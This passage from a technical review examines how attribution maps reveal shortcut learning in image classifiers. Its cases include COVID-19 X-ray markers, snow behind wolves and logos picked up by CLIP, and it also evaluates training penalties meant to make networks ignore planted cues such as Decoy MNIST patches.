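The first warning was that the networks did well on new images from the same sources as their training data but lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so different definitions of a positive case did not explain it.

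This made a shortcut likely but did not identify it. Attribution maps suggested several candidates. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19. Some could still have helped a network legitimately, for instance by giving it something to compare the lungs with.

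DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The networks changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers usually changed their predictions to match. The changes together were therefore enough to alter a prediction, but this experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

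The researchers got clearer evidence by editing the images directly. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the kind of marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other kind lowered them. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

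These edits prove that the markers influenced the output, but they do not measure how much of the lost performance the markers account for. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared on outside data and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both places. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. This does not show that they used either one to detect COVID-19, so the exact share remains unknown. Still, a good result at an outside hospital cannot rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too.

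Some COVID-19 shortcuts would be hard to see on any saliency map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the property is a possible shortcut. Both properties were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method finds shortcuts in the data without a map, but a further test is needed to show that a particular model uses them.

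### Wolves, huskies and newsgroups

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, though it is often mentioned alongside these discoveries. Lapuschkin and colleagues cite it as an example of the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom.

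"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. It showed 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning ten of the classifier's predictions, including two mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures again with LIME explanations.

| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
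|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Twelve students had already suspected the snow, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. The study also had no good classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust does not show that the explanations helped the students tell a good classifier from a bad one.

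The same paper describes a real shortcut that gets less attention. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94.0 per cent accurate on test posts, but only 57.3 per cent accurate on websites about the same subjects. It had learned from message headers and authors' names. When the researchers removed many such features and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the posts but rose to 69.0 per cent on the websites.

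In a separate experiment, people without machine learning expertise read LIME explanations and marked words for deletion. Retraining without those words also improved accuracy on the websites. The explanations gave people a short list of words, and they used their knowledge of religion to judge which were irrelevant. The improvement does not show that LIME had measured each word's importance correctly.

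### Models trained without labels

Many image classifiers now start from a model that has learned to turn pictures into lists of numbers, called representations, without labels for any particular task. A fault in that model can carry over to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults by asking why a model treats two pictures as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of picture $x$, the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products $\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, combines the LRP maps for each of these numbers:

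$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means pairing every pixel of one picture with every pixel of the other. The result shows which pairs of areas make the two pictures similar.

For PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, BiLRP highlighted lettering that two COVID-19 X-rays had in common. A classifier built on the model had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent. But it wrongly classified as positive 40 per cent of the negative images from the same online collection as the positive ones, and none of the negative images from an American hospital. This is consistent with the classifier relying on lettering, although the two sources differ in other ways and the 40 per cent figure comes from only 25 images.

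The evidence is stronger for CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. BiLRP suggested that it matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, it and two other models without task labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, appeared to respond to the people holding the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues tested classifiers built on these models in two ways. They added the logo to every truck picture, and they kept only the fish pictures that contained people. These are the accuracies in per cent:

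| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck test is an intervention because it adds the logo to the pictures. The logo hardly affected the other three models, so it did not simply hide the trucks. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought its accuracy with the logo back up to 85.0 per cent. The fish test only selects pictures, and pictures with people in them may be harder for other reasons. The model trained with labels also lost 2 points on them, so only the 7.5-point fall for Barlow Twins stands out.

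Kauffmann and colleagues blame such faults more on the training method than on the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in the picture helps it do this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough for that. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

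Their last case was a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of flawless products. Its LRP maps mostly highlighted the defects but also some of the background. Splitting the scores into coarse and fine patterns showed that the background part came mainly from fine detail. When the researchers switched to resizing software that smooths the picture, the share of defects missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, and the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. With a blur added at the input, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new. The test confirms that the detector was sensitive to fine detail, but smoothing lowers every anomaly score, so a new threshold might have recovered some of the missed defects.

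*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such behaviour in every detector it tested. It measured the problem by comparing maps with outlines of the true defects, so an error in the map can look like a fault in the detector. The resizing test is therefore better evidence.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

These cases do not show how often attribution maps reveal shortcuts. Suppose 1,000 teams each have a model with a shortcut, and maps reveal one shortcut in 50. Twenty teams could publish a discovery, and the other 980 would not know they had missed anything. The literature would contain 20 successes and no failures, even though the maps had failed 98 per cent of the time.

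The padding around the aeroplanes is a rare case in which researchers inspected the maps by hand, missed the fault and later found it another way. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the horse tag would probably still be unknown without methods such as LRP. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many other tags people have overlooked on maps.

The choice of what to test adds to the bias. Researchers edit a bright tag in a corner because it looks suspicious, but they are more likely to accept a map that highlights the lungs, even though the network may be responding to image sharpness there. Published cases therefore favour shortcuts that are visible, stay in one place and lie away from the object. False alarms are also less likely to be published, since a team that edits a highlighted mark and sees no change has little to report.

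Clark and colleagues add that researchers choose which pictures to show and which problems to study, and the informative cue may happen to be prominent in the ones they choose. Measuring a detection rate requires models whose faults are known in advance, along with models without faults to count false alarms, as in the study where 200 people rated dog-breed networks.

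## Training models to ignore a planted cue

An engineer who knows that a network uses the timestamp on X-rays can erase the timestamp and retrain. Alternatively, the engineer can leave it in and penalise the network during training whenever an attribution method gives the timestamp a high score. If the network then stops using the timestamp, the scores must have tracked its reliance to some degree. This tests the attribution method indirectly through the network's accuracy on images where the cue no longer predicts the label, so nobody has to judge an attribution map.

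### A penalty on the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks with the loss

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

Here $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 for features the network should ignore, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity inside the mask, and the third keeps the weights small.

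The main image test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so it reveals the digit, but in the test images the shade is random. A small network was 96 per cent accurate on ordinary digits, but after training with the patches it was only 55 per cent accurate on the test images. Penalising the gradient inside the patches brought accuracy back to the ordinary level.

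A second test used tiny coloured images with two perfectly reliable rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule, but switched to the other when Ross and colleagues penalised gradients on the corner pixels. Penalising gradients for both rules reduced accuracy to chance. This is the expected result if the gradient tracks what the network relies on, although the penalty was so strong that it may have outweighed the part of the loss that rewards correct predictions.

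Choosing $\lambda_1$ is hard because the validation images usually contain the cue too, so the engineer can't tell from validation accuracy which setting works. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are similar in size.

### Coloured digits and skin patches

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised a different score. Contextual decomposition splits a network's raw output into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of features, including interactions within the group, and a part that comes from everything else. The penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and a target $t$, which is zero for a cue that the network should ignore:

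$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_{i,S}\big\lVert\beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

The sum runs over images $i$ and groups of features $S$. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

| Dataset | No penalty | Contextual decomposition | Gradient | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
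| Coloured digits | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

In the second dataset, each digit has its own colour in training and the test set inverts the colours. A mask doesn't help here because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. This raised test accuracy to 31 per cent, well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing but far from solving the problem. With expected gradients, accuracy reached 10 per cent only when the penalty made the network ignore both colour and digit and give every image the same answer.

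The skin-lesion photographs contain an unplanted cue, a coloured patch beside the lesion in about half of the 19,372 benign images and none of the 2,282 malignant ones. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 with no penalty, 0.89 with the contextual decomposition penalty and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. Training without the patched images gave 0.88, so the patches had done little harm for a penalty to correct. The gradient penalty's poor result is also weak evidence, because memory limits forced small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings.

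### Which score makes the best penalty

On Decoy MNIST the three penalties are too close to rank. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, made the task harder by letting the decoy fill half of the image and swapping the two halves at random. They also tried a method with no attribution map at all, which trains the network to give the right answer however the pixels inside the mask $m$ change:

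$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$. In the version below, the worst change comes from a short search at each training step.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst digit (%) |
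|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Integrated gradients penalty | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Robustness to changes in the mask | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Robustness and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |

As a test of attribution methods, this result puts the gradient far ahead of integrated gradients, whereas integrated gradients with a well-chosen baseline had beaten the gradient on the rendered scenes of coloured shapes. The order probably reversed because a good penalty needs different qualities from a good map. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from its baseline value, so it hardly penalises a masked pixel close to that value, however sensitive the network is to the pixel. A penalty also ignores every score outside the mask, so a method that highlighted half the image by mistake could still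 make an excellent penalty.

Training with wrong masks is a more informative control. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six training methods on their own version of Decoy MNIST. With correct masks, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 percentage points and contextual decomposition by 18.2. With arbitrary masks, the gains were 3.3 and 17.8 points. The gradient penalty passes this control because most of its gain depended on correct masks. Nearly all of contextual decomposition's gain came from something other than its score for the patch, perhaps a general restraint on the network.

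Friedrich and colleagues also tried rewarding the network when Grad-CAM highlighted the right region, but a network can earn this reward while still using a decoy patch. On pictures of clothing with such a patch, accuracy was 58.2 per cent with the reward, 58.3 with no intervention and 89.4 with the gradient penalty.

### Flat at the training images

The gradient describes the function only at the point where the tester computes it. In Decoy MNIST's training set, the patch has only ten shades of grey. A network's response to the shade could be flat around each of these values and jump between them. Its gradient on the patch would then be zero for every training image, so the penalty would also be zero, but the network would still use the patch to identify the digit.

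Heo and colleagues produced a mild case of this with two features, one of which the network was supposed to ignore. The gradient penalty made the decision boundary independent of that feature at the training points, but the boundary curved between them. It straightened only when they also penalised large weights heavily. They also proved that the output of a Gaussian process, a standard model of random smooth functions, can still change with the cue even when the gradients are zero at all the training points, unless the function is very smooth overall. So the success on Decoy MNIST may be partly due to small networks and small weights, which make staircases difficult to learn.

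Smoothing also weakens the response to the digit. On the harder dataset, Heo and colleagues measured the typical size of the gradient on the decoy half. It was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with a second form of robust training, which computes a guaranteed bound on the effect of any change. The first figure is almost 3,000 times smaller because the penalty had flattened the function nearly everywhere, but the two networks had similar accuracies, at 72.5 and 68.1 per cent. Relative to the gradient on the digit half, the decoy's gradient was larger in the first network, at about a quarter, than in the second, at about a twentieth.

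Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, closed the gap between training points by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood:

$$\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

The new penalty covers a neighbourhood around each input, so it can detect a function that is flat at the input but changes in a step nearby. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy on the worst group of images was 22.4 per cent with no penalty, 85.4 with the ordinary gradient penalty and 94.7 with the best version of the new one. Penalising SmoothGrad instead of the plain gradient gave 85.3, so SmoothGrad's cleaner maps did not improve the penalty. On film reviews with a planted decoy, the ordinary penalty scored 64.7 and the new one 83.0, though results varied widely between runs. On the skin photographs, Ghitu and colleagues found that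 the ordinary penalty made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch, and its average accuracy fell from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent.

### Hidden reliance or a false alarm

A network might also learn to keep the penalised score low while using the cue in a way the score doesn't detect. Friedrich and colleagues looked for signs of this by computing several maps for each network. The last three columns give the average activation on the decoy patch, in per cent. The last row is for networks trained with no penalty on any map, but with extra images in which the patch was altered.

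| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Altered images | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Each penalty pushed its own score close to zero and left the others higher, which Friedrich and colleagues call overfitting to the explanation method. The accuracies suggest that the networks were not relying on the patch, although the higher scores look like hidden reliance. A network trained on digits without any patches also scored 98.8 per cent, so the network with the gradient penalty can hardly have been using the patch. Its remaining Grad-CAM and LIME scores are therefore mostly false alarms. The last row supports this, because LIME still gave the patch 36.9 although nothing in that network's training encouraged hidden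 reliance.

On the skin photographs, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score on the patches from 35.2 to 0.9, and accuracy stayed at 88.4 per cent. Accuracy is not enough to tell whether the network stopped using the patches. It may have switched to another cue, such as the dark corners that Friedrich and colleagues noticed in some images, or it may still use the patches, with only its Grad-CAM map changed.

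Heo and colleagues instead intervened on benign images by painting over the patches with the image's average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0 to 62.2 per cent with one of their two kinds of robust training, and from 98.5 to 81.6 per cent with the other. The painted area is itself slightly unusual, which may have lowered accuracy, and the results varied a lot between three runs. But falls this large suggest that the networks still relied on the patch after training meant to prevent it.

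### Better maps without better generalisation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether networks that generalise better also have saliency maps that agree better with the expected region. They began with images of one or two crosses, in which a small box in one of two corners indicated the class. The test set reversed the relationship between box and class. An unpenalised network had an AUC of 0 on it, so it relied completely on the box. Training that moved the attribution onto the crosses also improved the AUC.

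They then built two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, 90 per cent of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one source and 10 per cent from the other. In the second, 90 per cent of the training patients with pneumonia were X-rayed with the beam in one direction and 10 per cent with it in the other. The test sets reversed both links. The table gives AUC, followed by the IoU between the gradient map and the expected region.

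| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
| Background shuffled in training | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class outputs. ActDiff penalises any change in the network's internal activity when the pixels outside the region are shuffled. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, though the saliency map got slightly worse. GradMask had the best map, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt the value of saliency maps for diagnosing overfitting.

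The pneumonia result for GradMask is better than it looks, though. The test set reverses the cue, so an AUC of 0.20 means that the network relied on the beam direction. The rise to 0.49 means that it relied on the beam direction much less, but had not learned to recognise pneumonia instead. A single AUC does not separate reliance on the cue from the ability to recognise pneumonia.

The expected regions are also doubtful as ground truth. For the heart they were circles that excluded the edges of the image, and for pneumonia they were boxes around the affected areas. The source of an X-ray or the direction of the beam affects the whole image, including the part inside the expected region, so a network could rely on the cue using only that part and still have a map that looks perfect. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a cue from inside the mask, and suggest that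 the causes of poor generalisation may not always have a location. Their results are strong evidence against judging a network by how sensible its map looks, but weaker evidence about whether the maps were faithful, since the two measures did agree when the cue was a box in a corner.

### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used small or convolutional networks. Heo and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on their harder digits. A penalty on its attention map raised average accuracy only from 10.0 to 19.0 per cent, while robust training reached 64.6 per cent.

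Recent work on larger transformers reports more success, but without a planted cue. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) used a language model to name the typical parts of each object, such as a bird's beak, and a segmentation model to locate them. They then fine-tuned pretrained networks on 1,500 images so that a version of LRP for transformers highlighted only those parts. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points across four networks (one of them convolutional), even for classes left out of the fine-tuning.

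The choice of map made little difference. Fine-tuning raised one transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A from about 16 per cent to 27.8 with the LRP maps and 25.9 with Grad-CAM. The paper's figures for the LRP version range from 24.1 to 27.8 in different comparisons, so the gap between the maps could be noise.

The loss also needs a term that keeps the network's predictions close to its original ones. Elisha and colleagues report that without this term, the maps closely match the target regions but accuracy suffers. In one comparison, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 18.0 per cent without the term and 24.1 per cent with it. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), which tested a different penalty on networks with structured outputs, describes the opposite failure in a vision transformer that stayed accurate under a strong penalty but lost any usable pattern in its attributions.
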